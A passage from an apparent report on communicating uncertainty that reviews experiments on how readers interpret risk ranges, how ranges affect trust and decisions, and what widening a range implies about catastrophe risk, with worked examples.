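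Order doesn't explain everything, because people gave the second study more weight when it was the higher one. A separate test with the lymph cancer points the same way. The researchers told people that several studies averaged 130 per million. The studies ranged from 125 to 155 for one group and from 105 to 135 for another. If people were drawn equally towards either end, the first group would have answered above 130 and the second below it. The first group's mean was significantly higher, but the second group's was 130.4, almost exactly the average. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that people react mainly to the possibility of a much worse figure and less to the width of the spread.

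A person who answers 191 may believe that the risk in Area A is 191 per million. Or they may believe that it is 175 and be willing to accept a slightly higher known risk to avoid an unknown one, as people do with Ellsberg's urn. The researchers called the effect "ambiguous belief aversion", but their method can't separate the belief from the aversion. The distinction matters to a publisher who wants to know whether people have understood the figures, but makes little difference to one who wants to know what people will do.

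### The pull of the higher estimate

In their draft report on the experiment, Viscusi and Magat found no evidence of "alarmist behavior", meaning giving information more weight than a rational learner could. In the article, Viscusi and colleagues warned that the minority who fix on the worst figure could greatly influence how society responds. The two conclusions are compatible because a fifth of readers can be enough to have that influence, for example by filling a public meeting.

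*Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (Viscusi, 1997) reports a survey about environmental risks in which people whose sources disagreed put "inordinate weight on the high risk assessment". They did so whether the information came from government or industry, so distrust of one kind of source can't be the whole explanation. Viscusi suggested that this may be why the public often overreacts to well-publicized risks.

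Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found that people given two risk figures put too much weight on the higher one, particularly when experts disagreed, but that smokers were more likely to take a simple average. Smokers may be less troubled by an uncertain danger because they live with a known one, or they may be practised at discounting bad news. Two readers can therefore see the same pair of figures and act on different risks, even if neither has misread them.

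In another experiment, by Johnson and Slovic, people read that a chemical in drinking water most likely posed a cancer risk of 1 in a million, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that about half the participants thought the highest figure was the correct one, even though they had been given a best estimate along with the range, as supporters of single numbers ask. The participants were a convenience sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole public.

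Van der Bles and colleagues also describe research by Han and others on the risk of colon cancer. In focus groups with 48 American adults, most people worried more when the risk was given as "between 5% and 13%" than as "9%", although some reacted the other way or didn't care. In later experiments, a range in text raised worry and perceived risk compared with a single figure. A range on a bar graph lowered both, but a further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph. Optimistic people worried less when they saw the range, perhaps because it includes numbers below the best estimate.

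Related evidence comes from people who saw no figures. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, asked Americans what they would pay each year to remove a contaminant from their water and whether they thought it was a risk to them.

| Contaminant | Believed it affected them | Not sure | Believed it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles | $205 | $174 | $60 |
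| Atrazine, a weedkiller | $229 | $168 | $83 |

If payments rise in proportion to the probability of being affected, the unsure group acted as if that probability were about 79% for BPA and 58% for atrazine. These figures are rough, because people sorted themselves into the groups and those who answered "not sure" may differ in other ways. But both are above 50%, which fits the pattern of people leaning toward the higher estimate.

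### The distribution a reader imagines

Readers also differ in how likely they think each value inside a range is. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) examined this in three studies, reported in *At Home on the Range*. Most people thought either that every value was equally likely (a uniform distribution) or that values near the middle were more likely (roughly a normal distribution, or bell curve). Some thought the ends were more likely than the middle (a U-shaped distribution).

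They found similar patterns whether the range was for a probability or for an outcome, but the two kinds of range affect decisions differently. Suppose a reader sees "1 to 10%" and must decide once whether to buy a precaution. The uniform, normal and U-shaped distributions all have an average of 5.5%, and only the average matters to that decision. A reader who imagines the wrong symmetrical shape would therefore make the same decision as one who imagines the right one.

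Suppose an engineer reads that the sea will rise by 0.4 to 1.0 metres and has a barrier that can cope with 0.9. The chance that water gets over the barrier is about 17% if every value is equally likely, and about 10% if the range is the middle 95% of a normal distribution. It is 50% if only the two ends are possible and equally likely, which is the most extreme U shape. The average rise is 0.7 metres in all three cases, but the damage jumps at 0.9 metres, so the risk depends on the shape of the distribution. Omitting the shape therefore loses more information for an outcome range than for a probability range.

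Dieckmann and colleagues found that more people imagined a bell curve when the range came with a best estimate, and that simple graphs reduced the differences between readers. According to Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, a plain curve of the distribution conveys its shape better than a box plot, which shows a box with a line extending from each end.

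Graphs can mislead too. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment by Savelli and Joslyn in which people saw forecasts that gave a range of possible temperatures. When a graph showed the range and a separate key gave its probability, people tended to focus on one end, apparently because they thought the range ran from the coldest to the warmest part of the day. This happened much less when a sentence gave the range and its probability together.

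### Numeracy

Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who are better with numbers were more likely to imagine a bell curve. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, found almost the reverse. They gave 200 psychology students the average annual rainfall of four invented towns, each with a range that would probably contain next year's total. For example, a town might average 30 inches, with a 95% chance of a total within 12 inches of that. Students then estimated the chance of a total within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, and the researchers used these estimates to reconstruct the distribution each student had in mind.

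The ranges all described the same bell curve and differed only in whether they covered 95%, 90%, 75% or 60% of it. The table compares the correct answers with those of someone who treats every value in the 95% range as equally likely.

| Distance from the average | Bell curve | All values in the range equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 inches | 38% | 24% |
| Within 6 inches | 68% | 48% |
| Within 9 inches | 86% | 71% |

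Students found 90% and 95% ranges, the two that scientists use most, the hardest to interpret. They were more likely to imagine a flat distribution, or a bell curve that was too spread out, than students who saw a range with moderate coverage, such as 75%. Rinne and Mazzocco had expected this, because the outer parts of a wide range contain so little probability. Cutting 2 inches from each end of the 95% range makes it 17% narrower but lowers the probability only to about 90%, so people who adjust in proportion to the width will subtract too much.

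The students who scored best on a mathematics test made more accurate estimates overall but were also more likely to imagine a flat distribution. They may have been doing arithmetic. Someone who works out that 6 inches is half of 12, and so halves the 95%, has calculated correctly but has assumed a flat distribution without being told to. Dieckmann and colleagues asked about perceived shapes more directly, and their participants weren't all students answering within 20 seconds, so the two results may not conflict. Together, they suggest that a publisher shouldn't count on readers' skill with numbers to make up for a missing explanation.

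### Reading what one wants to read

When a range is given without a stated distribution, readers' own views can also affect which values they think are likely. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) showed in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affect the distribution they imagine. As van der Bles and colleagues explain, people tended to see a distribution that suited their beliefs about global warming. Someone who doubts that warming is serious can suppose that the low end is likely, and someone who is alarmed can suppose that the high end is, without either of them rejecting the scientists' figures.

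Wishful reading persisted after the researchers controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. Stating the correct interpretation weakened it. Publishers who mean something definite by a range may therefore be able to reduce wishful reading by adding a sentence that explains the range. An explanation helps less when "1 to 10%" is a credal interval, because a reader who wants to believe 1% then learns that no other value is better supported.

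Hart and colleagues expect a substantial minority of readers to focus on the ends of whatever range an agency publishes. The reasons they list are unclear wording, distrust of scientific advice, and strategy, since a campaigner can quote whichever end suits the cause. A single figure avoids this problem, but a motivated reader can still choose to accept or dismiss it.

### One vague source or two that disagree

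The five forecasters, whose answers ranged from 0.5% to 20%, could publish "0.5 to 20%" as a joint range, or they could say that one of them thinks 0.5% and another 20%. Both give the same lowest and highest figures, but the joint range describes one imprecise source, while the separate figures describe precise sources that disagree. The shoppers in Viscusi's study saw only separate figures that disagreed.

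McDowell and Kause (2021), in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, compared the two with a single figure and with no figure. They recruited 1,717 people online and described two invented allergy drugs. In one version, 50 of every 100 people on a placebo had a strong allergic reaction. For people on the drug, participants read one of four things:

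- 40 in 100 would have a reaction.
- Between 30 and 50 in 100 would.
- One study found 30 in 100, and another found 50.
- There weren't enough studies to estimate the number.

Each participant then gave a best estimate of how many people in a new group of 100 taking the drug would have a reaction. These figures are again probabilities, because if 40 in 100 have a reaction, a patient in that group has a 40% chance of one.

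| What participants read | Gave the single figure or the midpoint exactly | Chose the upper figure | Chose the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | 69% | n/a | n/a |
| A range | 65% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Two conflicting studies | 68% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

When people read a range or two conflicting studies, they took the midpoint about as often as they repeated a single figure when given one. Few chose either end, and those who did showed no clear preference for the higher one. It made little difference whether the uncertainty came from imprecision or from conflict. Similarly, Kuhn had found that people rated environmental hazards as about equally risky whether they read one figure, a range, conflicting figures or a verbal description of the uncertainty. With climate forecasts, the two kinds of uncertainty sometimes have different effects. McDowell and Kause cite research in which people's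 estimates were further from the experts' when the experts' ranges conflicted than when a single range was wide. Conflict also tends to harm people's attitudes, including their trust, more than imprecision does.

Readers also seem to treat a range such as "30 to 50" as one piece of information, without giving extra weight to the number they read last. McDowell and Kause always put the lower number first in their range, as published ranges nearly always do, and as many people chose the bottom of the range as the top. For the two conflicting studies, they varied which came first, so any extra weight on the last figure would have cancelled out.

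It is less clear why so few of these people relied on the worst figure when 13 of 58 shoppers did. Several differences between the studies may have contributed. McDowell and Kause asked for a best estimate, while the shoppers chose where to live and could act on a dislike of uncertainty. The uncertain number was the benefit of a medicine rather than a threat from pollution. Two-thirds of the online participants had a degree. And 30 to 50 in 100 is a familiar quantity, whereas few people have any feeling for the difference between 110 and 240 in a million. Most catastrophe estimates are closer to the shoppers' unfamiliar figures.

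Publishers who prefer to give no figure risk leaving readers to make their own estimates, which can vary widely. Among people who were told only that there was too little evidence for an estimate, about half guessed that the drug would prevent at least 20 reactions in every 100 people, and nearly a fifth halved the placebo figure. About another fifth assumed that the drug did nothing. On average, their answers were 15 points from the group's median, compared with about 4 points for people who saw a range or two conflicting studies.

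### Ranges that cover multiples

Taking the midpoint is reasonable for "30 to 50 in 100" but a poor rule for most published ranges about catastrophes, whose upper figure is often ten or a hundred times the lower one. The midpoint of "0.1 to 10%" is 5.05%, which is five times the median if the publisher's distribution is lognormal. Lowering the bottom of that range from 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce the midpoint only to just over 5%. Averaging alone can therefore make the upper figure dominate a reader's estimate, even if the reader feels no alarm or dislike of uncertainty. Of the experiments described here, only Johnson and Slovic's used a range this wide, from zero to ten times the best estimate.

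Hart and colleagues describe a choice that publishers face because some readers will always focus on the ends of a range. An agency can publish a wide range, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile, which discloses extreme values but draws those readers to an extreme figure. Or it can publish the 25th to the 75th percentile, whose ends are less extreme, and risk criticism for leaving out the higher values in its own assessment.

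The middle half of the lognormal distribution behind "1 to 10%" runs from about 2 to 5%. A reader who takes the midpoint of "2 to 5%" gets 3.5%, which is closer to the distribution's mean of 4.0% than the 5.5% midpoint of "1 to 10%" is. A reader who takes the upper end gets 5% instead of 10%. But there is an even chance that the value lies outside "2 to 5%", and a reader who doesn't know that will think 8% has been ruled out.

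## Effects of a range on trust and on decisions

Admitting uncertainty doesn't seem to reduce trust on average, although many scientists and officials leave uncertainty out of public statements because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments that compared a message admitting uncertainty with one that didn't. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments had found no significant effect.

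When effects are small, a null result from one experiment is weak evidence of no effect. Researchers usually report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. When d is 0.1, a random person from the higher group has about a 53% chance of giving a higher answer than a random person from the lower group. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 200 in each group, the effect must be about 0.28 or larger to give the same chance of detection. Pooling many studies makes up for small samples, but not for flaws that the studies share.

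One such flaw is in the control messages, which are supposed to contain no uncertainty. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), 18 of the 28 experiments used control messages with words such as "about" or "maybe". Some control messages presented the facts as certain and others only left out the uncertainty, and readers may respond differently to the two. Dries and colleagues still found no effect when they kept only the seven studies without major flaws. But 27 of the 28 experiments used invented texts, and almost all measured trust immediately after people had read them. Sixteen of the experiments expressed uncertainty only in words, so the meta-analysis is mainly about admitting uncertainty and only partly about publishing a range.

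Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found small effects that depended on the type of uncertainty. The table gives the values of d, with an asterisk marking the statistically significant ones.

| Type of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific knowledge | +0.09* | −0.05 |
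| Limits of measurement or method, often given as a range | −0.06 | −0.15* |
| Disagreement among experts or studies | −0.08 | −0.12* |

Credibility here means trust in a message or its source, and attitudes are how favourably people view the message's subject. A range may therefore make readers view a claim less favourably without lowering their trust in the person who made it. The evidence for this is thin, because the −0.15 comes from only three studies. An earlier survey, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found that error ranges and probabilities had only positive or null effects. Guo and colleagues also found that none of the three types significantly changed what people intended to do.

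### A range or "it could be higher or lower"

The largest experiments tested ranges directly, mostly outcome ranges around official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some readers also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". People then rated their trust from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages across the three topics.

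| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by a d of 0.15, and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. A range reduced trust in the source by 0.03, which could easily be chance, and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.21.

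The third experiment is the most useful for a publisher choosing between "1 to 10%" and "4%, with a range of 1 to 10%". People read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure didn't significantly reduce trust. But when the text gave only the two ends of the range, trust was about half a point lower than for the single figure. This suggests that publishers should give their best estimate along with the range, though the evidence isn't strong. The version "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust by about half a point, despite containing the same information as the range with its best estimate, and a similar version in the next experiment didn't significantly reduce trust.

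The last experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw, at random, "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but didn't affect trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7, and the range was narrow. The effect of a wide range from an agency that people doubt is harder to predict.

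Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a probability range in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10 to 34%, and another read that the percentage could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. The effects on trust varied little between countries, except that the range reduced trust more in South Korea.

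Both teams' control texts used the kind of hedge that Dries and colleagues criticize, such as "about 17%". Kerr and colleagues defend theirs by citing the earlier experiments, in which adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't make people see it as more uncertain.

A more serious concern is that readers may not take in the range at all. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK the average number of COVID-19 deaths per day, either for the past week or as a forecast for the next. People who saw a range rated the figure no more uncertain than people who didn't, and trusted it just as much. If they hardly noticed the range, that would explain why it didn't lower their trust, but they can't have learned much from it either. In one of van der Bles's experiments, perceived uncertainty accounted for the whole loss of trust. The results in the other experiments are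 more reassuring, because people there saw the figure as less certain when it came with a range and still trusted the source.

Kerr and colleagues, however, cite another COVID-19 study in which people who read a forecast of deaths given as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who read a single number. They also found no case in which admitting uncertainty increased trust.

### A full range or a worst case

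Howe and colleagues (2019) found such an increase when they showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise from global warming. Some people read only a best guess, some read a best guess and a worst case, and some read a best guess with both a best and a worst case. Compared with the best guess alone, the full range increased trust in scientists and acceptance of the prediction, but adding only the worst case did not. Agencies that publish only a reasonable worst case might therefore miss the gain in trust from a full range, although Howe and colleagues tested a sea level prediction and not a planning scenario.

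The gain disappeared when the message with the full range also said that nobody can quantify the full effects of the rise because storm surges are unpredictable. The sentence "it could be higher or lower" did similar harm. In both cases readers learn that there is uncertainty but not its limits. Kerr and colleagues suggest that people dislike the vague sentence for the same reason they avoid unknown odds. But an honest estimate of a catastrophe's probability often needs a sentence of this kind, because the range usually leaves out causes that nobody has thought of.

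### Honesty and competence

Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, who began testing the effect of ranges on trust in the 1990s, found that a range made an agency seem more honest to some people and less competent to others. In their view, the impression of honesty "did not seem to offset concerns about the agency's competence". *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes a study in which 66% of participants thought a source more honest because it discussed the uncertainty in its numbers. An experiment that measures only overall trust can miss such effects if a gain in perceived honesty cancels a loss in perceived competence. The BBC experiment measured perceived competence separately and found no change.

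Trust also depends on who reveals the uncertainty. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes an experiment in which news readers trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists themselves disclosed the limits of their work. Trust tends to be lower when experts disagree, for instance when half think aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease and half deny it, than when they all agree that the question is uncertain. The five forecasters from earlier might therefore keep more trust by giving a joint range than by arguing in public, but readers would not learn that the forecasters disagree.

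### What readers already believe

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people for their views on COVID-19 vaccines and 1,001 people for their views on extreme weather. Each person then read one of two contrasting pieces of evidence, with or without a statement of uncertainty. The more the evidence agreed with what people already believed, the more the statement of uncertainty tended to reduce their trust in the information and its source, but it tended to increase trust when the evidence went against their beliefs.

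A reader worried about vaccines, for example, would trust a reassuring study more if it admitted its limits, while a reader confident in vaccines would trust it less. In an audience split evenly between the two, these opposite reactions could average out to zero, which might explain some of the null results in the meta-analysis. Stating the uncertainty didn't push the two sides further apart in their trust or their beliefs.

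Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern in an experiment on migration to the UK, where people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. But everyone in that experiment read the same figure, and we can't tell from people's attitudes to immigration whether the figure was higher or lower than they expected. The design with two contrasting pieces of evidence is a better test of whether agreement matters.

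If the same holds for catastrophes, a range would help an agency with people who think its estimate is wrong and hurt it slightly with people who agree. An agency trying to persuade sceptics would gain more than it lost by giving a range, but a campaign that depends on its existing supporters might prefer a single figure.

### When the finding changes

Experiments that measure trust straight after reading leave out the situation in which admitting uncertainty may help most, when the evidence later changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine wasn't linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. The authority then reported that there was a link after all. They concluded that "communicating uncertainty buffers against a loss of trust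 when evidence changes" (quoted in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024).

The randomized trial *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* compared two announcements about how well a COVID-19 vaccine works, one giving a single figure and the other a range. When later evidence showed that the vaccine worked less well, people who had read the single figure lost more trust in the government representative than people who had read the range. But the announcement with the range also explained why the figure was uncertain, so the trial can't separate the effect of the range from the effect of the explanation.

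For catastrophe estimates, this protection matters more when new evidence is likely than when nobody expects to learn much more about the risk. The published probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 changed several times in a week, and an agency that had treated its first figure as settled would have had to explain each change.

### Whether the answer is knowable

Readers might also judge a range by whether they think the expert could have known the answer. A range for the number of people unemployed today can look like poor work, while a single figure for the result of next month's election can look overconfident. In *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) compare how credible people find ranges and single numbers when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and when it comes from chance.

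The second study by Kerr and colleagues is a partial test, because some people read about deaths in the past week and others read a forecast. People given a single figure or a range thought the forecast was more uncertain than the count of past deaths, but both groups trusted the forecast as much as the count. The comparison is imperfect because the study used real figures, and the range for the forecast was much wider (371 to 1,081 deaths a day, against 439 to 698 for the past week).

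Publishers of catastrophe estimates can't be sure whether readers will attribute the uncertainty to chance or to gaps in knowledge. Readers may treat a pandemic as a matter of luck and an asteroid impact as something astronomers should be able to calculate.

### Whether uncertainty improves decisions

Trust is worth little if readers then choose badly. In Seattle, the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues have tested decisions by asking people to manage a road company in winter. In one set of experiments, which she and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, salting the roads cost $1,000, and the company paid a $6,000 penalty if the roads froze without salt. Someone who wants to minimize the expected cost should salt whenever the probability of freezing is above

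$$\frac{1{,}000}{6{,}000}\approx 17\%$$

A single-number forecast of the overnight low doesn't give the probability of freezing. Suppose the forecast is 35°F, three degrees above freezing, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2 degrees, there is a 7% chance of freezing, and salting isn't worthwhile. If it is 4 degrees, there is a 23% chance, and the company should salt. Managers who see only "35°F" have to guess which standard deviation applies.

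People who received an uncertainty estimate with the temperature forecast made better decisions than people who received only the temperature, salting the roads more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. They also trusted the forecast more and kept acting on it when the researchers made it less accurate, while people with only the temperature became reluctant to act. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but people who received both advice and an uncertainty estimate made the best decisions.

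*Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* (Simianu, Grounds and colleagues, 2016), which Joslyn co-wrote, describes the error that such estimates correct. People tend to risk a large loss rather than accept a smaller, certain loss to avoid it, which is the same mistake as skipping a worthwhile precaution. Giving them probabilities moves their choices towards the option with the best expected result.

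Both sides can cite these results. Readers benefited from learning about the uncertainty around a quantity, which counts against publishing "35°F" alone. But the information that helped them was a probability, and a supporter of single numbers would also tell the road manager "23%". The experiments didn't test whether "15 to 30%" leads to better decisions than "23%". For a single decision with a fixed loss, the earlier calculation implies that the range shouldn't lead to better ones, provided 23% is the forecaster's average.

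LeClerc and Joslyn also used the road task to study false alarms, which are a problem for anyone who warns of unlikely disasters. Slightly fewer false alarms made little difference to whether people followed the advice, but giving people the probability made them more willing to follow it and improved their decisions. A manager who reads "20%" and sees no ice has no reason to think the forecaster was wrong.

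Joslyn and LeClerc reported in 2016 that adding uncertainty estimates to climate projections increased people's trust in the projections. They had suspected that readers mistake differences between single-figure projections for a dispute about whether the climate is changing. A range can show that scientists expect differences of that size.

### Confidence ratings and willingness to act

Some publishers give a confidence rating with a figure, as UKHSA does for its risk bands. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested how such ratings affect decisions about whether to send help in cold weather, using a task based on the distribution of emergency aid in Peru. The researchers calculated that the best choice changed from doing nothing to sending help at a forecast of just under 34°F. People given no information about the forecaster's confidence took more risk than they should have. Including this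 information brought choices closer to the best ones overall, though people told that confidence was low were too cautious.

A rating of the evidence can also make people rely less on a figure. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* tested notes about the quality of the evidence behind a public health claim. People who learned that the quality was low or uncertain trusted the information less and gave it less weight in their decisions. A note that the quality was high had about the same effect as no note, which suggests that people assume the evidence is good unless told otherwise. If a weak estimate has no note, readers will therefore give it more weight than it deserves.

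Relying less on a figure doesn't always lead to a worse decision. *Navigating doubt* (2026) found that uncertainty about a new medicine made people think it less effective and made them less willing to take it, whatever the source of the uncertainty. A doctor who is sure the medicine works might see this reluctance as harmful, but some caution is reasonable if the evidence is weak. Many experiments measure only whether people accept a message, not whether they are right to. The road and aid experiments are more informative because the researchers could calculate the best choice.

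Economists have also tested how people use ranges to form expectations. *Anchors aweigh*, a Bank of England study by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, found that the public and experts understood fan charts well. These charts show a forecast as a line with shaded bands that widen into the future. In an experiment with 1,600 people in the UK, single-number forecasts anchored people's expectations only marginally better than forecasts with a range. Even a small loss of anchoring matters to a central bank, which needs the public to expect roughly the inflation it forecasts, but showing the uncertainty seems to do little harm.

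### Small probabilities of very large losses

Hardly any of this evidence concerns a tiny probability of a huge loss. Johnson and Slovic's drinking-water experiment used a small probability, but the loss was one person's illness. In the trust experiments, people mostly judged statistics such as unemployment, which official bodies publish every month and later revise. Readers have some reason to trust statisticians who have often been roughly right, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

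The ranges in these experiments were also fairly narrow. The top of the range was 11% above the bottom for the BBC, 3.4 times the bottom for COVID-19 hospital figures, and about 13 times the bottom for the fall in unemployment, the widest of the ranges. By contrast, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the extinction tournament had a top 48 times its bottom.

Decisions about rare events are even harder to test. The road managers faced a threshold of 17% and made their choices over many simulated nights, so they could see how often the roads froze. If the researchers had set the probability of freezing at 0.1% each night, about 90% of managers would have seen no ice in 100 nights. A manager who never salted would usually have finished with more money than one who took a sensible precaution. Researchers could still calculate the best choice, but participants would mostly learn from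 experience that precautions waste money.

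## What a wider range implies about the risk itself

When a publisher replaces "2 to 5%" with "1 to 10%", the risk may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. Readers can often calculate which if they know what the range describes and how the disaster depends on the uncertain quantity.

### A range of probabilities and one decision

For one decision with a fixed loss, a wider range for the probability means more risk only if its average is higher. If all the values in a range are equally likely, "1 to 3%" and "0 to 4%" both average 2%, and a reader should pay the same for a precaution under either. "0 to 10%" averages 5%. A probability can't be below zero, so a range that already starts at zero can only widen upwards, which raises this average.

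Ranges for catastrophes usually cover multiples, and widening one of these tends to raise the average even when the best guess stays put. Suppose a forecaster's median is 1%, with a 90% range of 0.32 to 3.2%, which is a factor of about 3.2 either way. The forecaster then begins to doubt the data and widens the range to a factor of ten, 0.1 to 10%. If the distribution is lognormal, with median m and a 90% range that runs from m/k to m × k, its average is

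$$\bar q = m\,e^{s^2/2},\qquad s=\frac{\ln k}{1.645}$$

For the narrower range, s is 0.70 and the average is about 1.3%. For the wider one, s is 1.40 and the average is about 2.7%. The median hasn't moved, but a precaution that costs 2 units and prevents a loss of 100 has gone from a bad purchase to a good one. Dividing 1% by ten takes away only 0.9 percentage points, while multiplying it by ten adds 9. (A lognormal distribution gives a tiny weight to impossible probabilities above 100%. Capping them at 100% lowers the wider average only to about 2.6%.)

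The forecaster could have widened the range without raising the average, but only by lowering the median to about 0.48%, which would make the new range 0.05 to 4.8%. A reader who sees only the two ends can't easily tell whether the forecaster held the median or the average fixed, so a publisher who widens a range should say which one stayed the same.

A credal interval has no average, so the effect of widening it depends on the decision rule. Someone who follows the worst-case rule will pay up to 3 units to prevent a loss of 100 if the range is 1 to 3%, and up to 4 if it widens to 0 to 4%, so they treat a wider range like a higher risk. Under E-admissibility, the same widening only adds to the precautions the person is undecided about, from those that cost between 1 and 3 units to any that cost up to 4.

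### A range of outcomes and a threshold

Outcome ranges behave differently, because the disaster often begins at a particular value. Suppose forecasters expect a river to peak at 3 metres behind a wall 5 metres high, and their errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that the water tops the wall is

$$P(\text{flood})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where T is the height of the wall, μ the expected peak, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(z) the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre.

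| Expected peak | Standard deviation | 90% range for the peak | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m | 1.4–4.6 m | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.5–5.5 m | 9.1% |
| 6 m | 1 m | 4.4–7.6 m | 84% |
| 6 m | 1.5 m | 3.5–8.5 m | 75% |

With an expected peak of 3 metres, increasing the standard deviation by half makes a flood four times as likely. With an expected peak of 6 metres, a flood is already more likely than not, and a larger standard deviation makes it less likely. In both cases, the probability of a flood approaches 50% as the standard deviation grows.

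Within each pair of rows, the distribution widens but the average peak stays the same, which is called a mean-preserving spread. Even without a threshold, such a spread can raise the expected damage if damage rises faster as the outcome gets worse. Economists often assume this of climate damages.

As with the 3-metre river, people seldom expect a catastrophe, so a wider range of outcomes usually means more risk. However, a range can widen on only one side. If new data led forecasters to think the river might peak at 0.5 metres, but gave no new information about high water, the range would be wider and a flood slightly less likely.

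### A risk that recurs every year

A fixed probability of 1% a year adds up to a large one over a century:

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Now suppose nobody knows the annual probability, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe within the century is lower:

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\left(1-0.98^{100}\right)\approx 43\%$$

| Period | Probability known to be 1% a year | Equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year |
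|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 years | 63% | 43% |
| 500 years | 99% | 50% |

At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 63%. Doubling the annual risk to 2% raises that chance by only 24 points, to 87%, because a catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, and much of the extra risk falls in years after it would already have happened. Lowering the annual risk to 0% reduces the chance by 63 points.

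This applies only to catastrophes that can happen at most once. A town can flood repeatedly, and the expected number of floods in 100 years is one in both columns. The uncertainty must also be about something that stays the same from year to year. If the annual probability switched at random between 0 and 2% each year, the probability over the century would be 63% again.

When the annual probability is unknown, years without a catastrophe are also evidence about it. If it is initially judged equally likely to be 2% or zero, the estimate for the first year is 1%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the chance that it is 2% falls to 27%, and the estimate for the following year falls to 0.53%. Someone who was certain that the probability was 1% would still estimate 1% after those 50 years.

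The same kind of uncertainty that lowers the risk over a century raises it when several things must all fail. Suppose two safeguards share a design, and each fails independently at that design's failure rate. If the rate is known to be 10%, the probability that both fail is 1%. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 20%, each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing, but the probability that both fail is half of 4%, or 2%.

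### The chance that the argument is wrong

Uncertainty can also concern the whole argument behind an estimate. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only its probability if the report's argument is sound. Let p be the report's figure, f the chance that its argument is flawed, and r the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Their formula for the full probability P then amounts to

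$$P=p\,(1-f)+r\,f$$

In their example, the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. Then

$$P=10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

The answer is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

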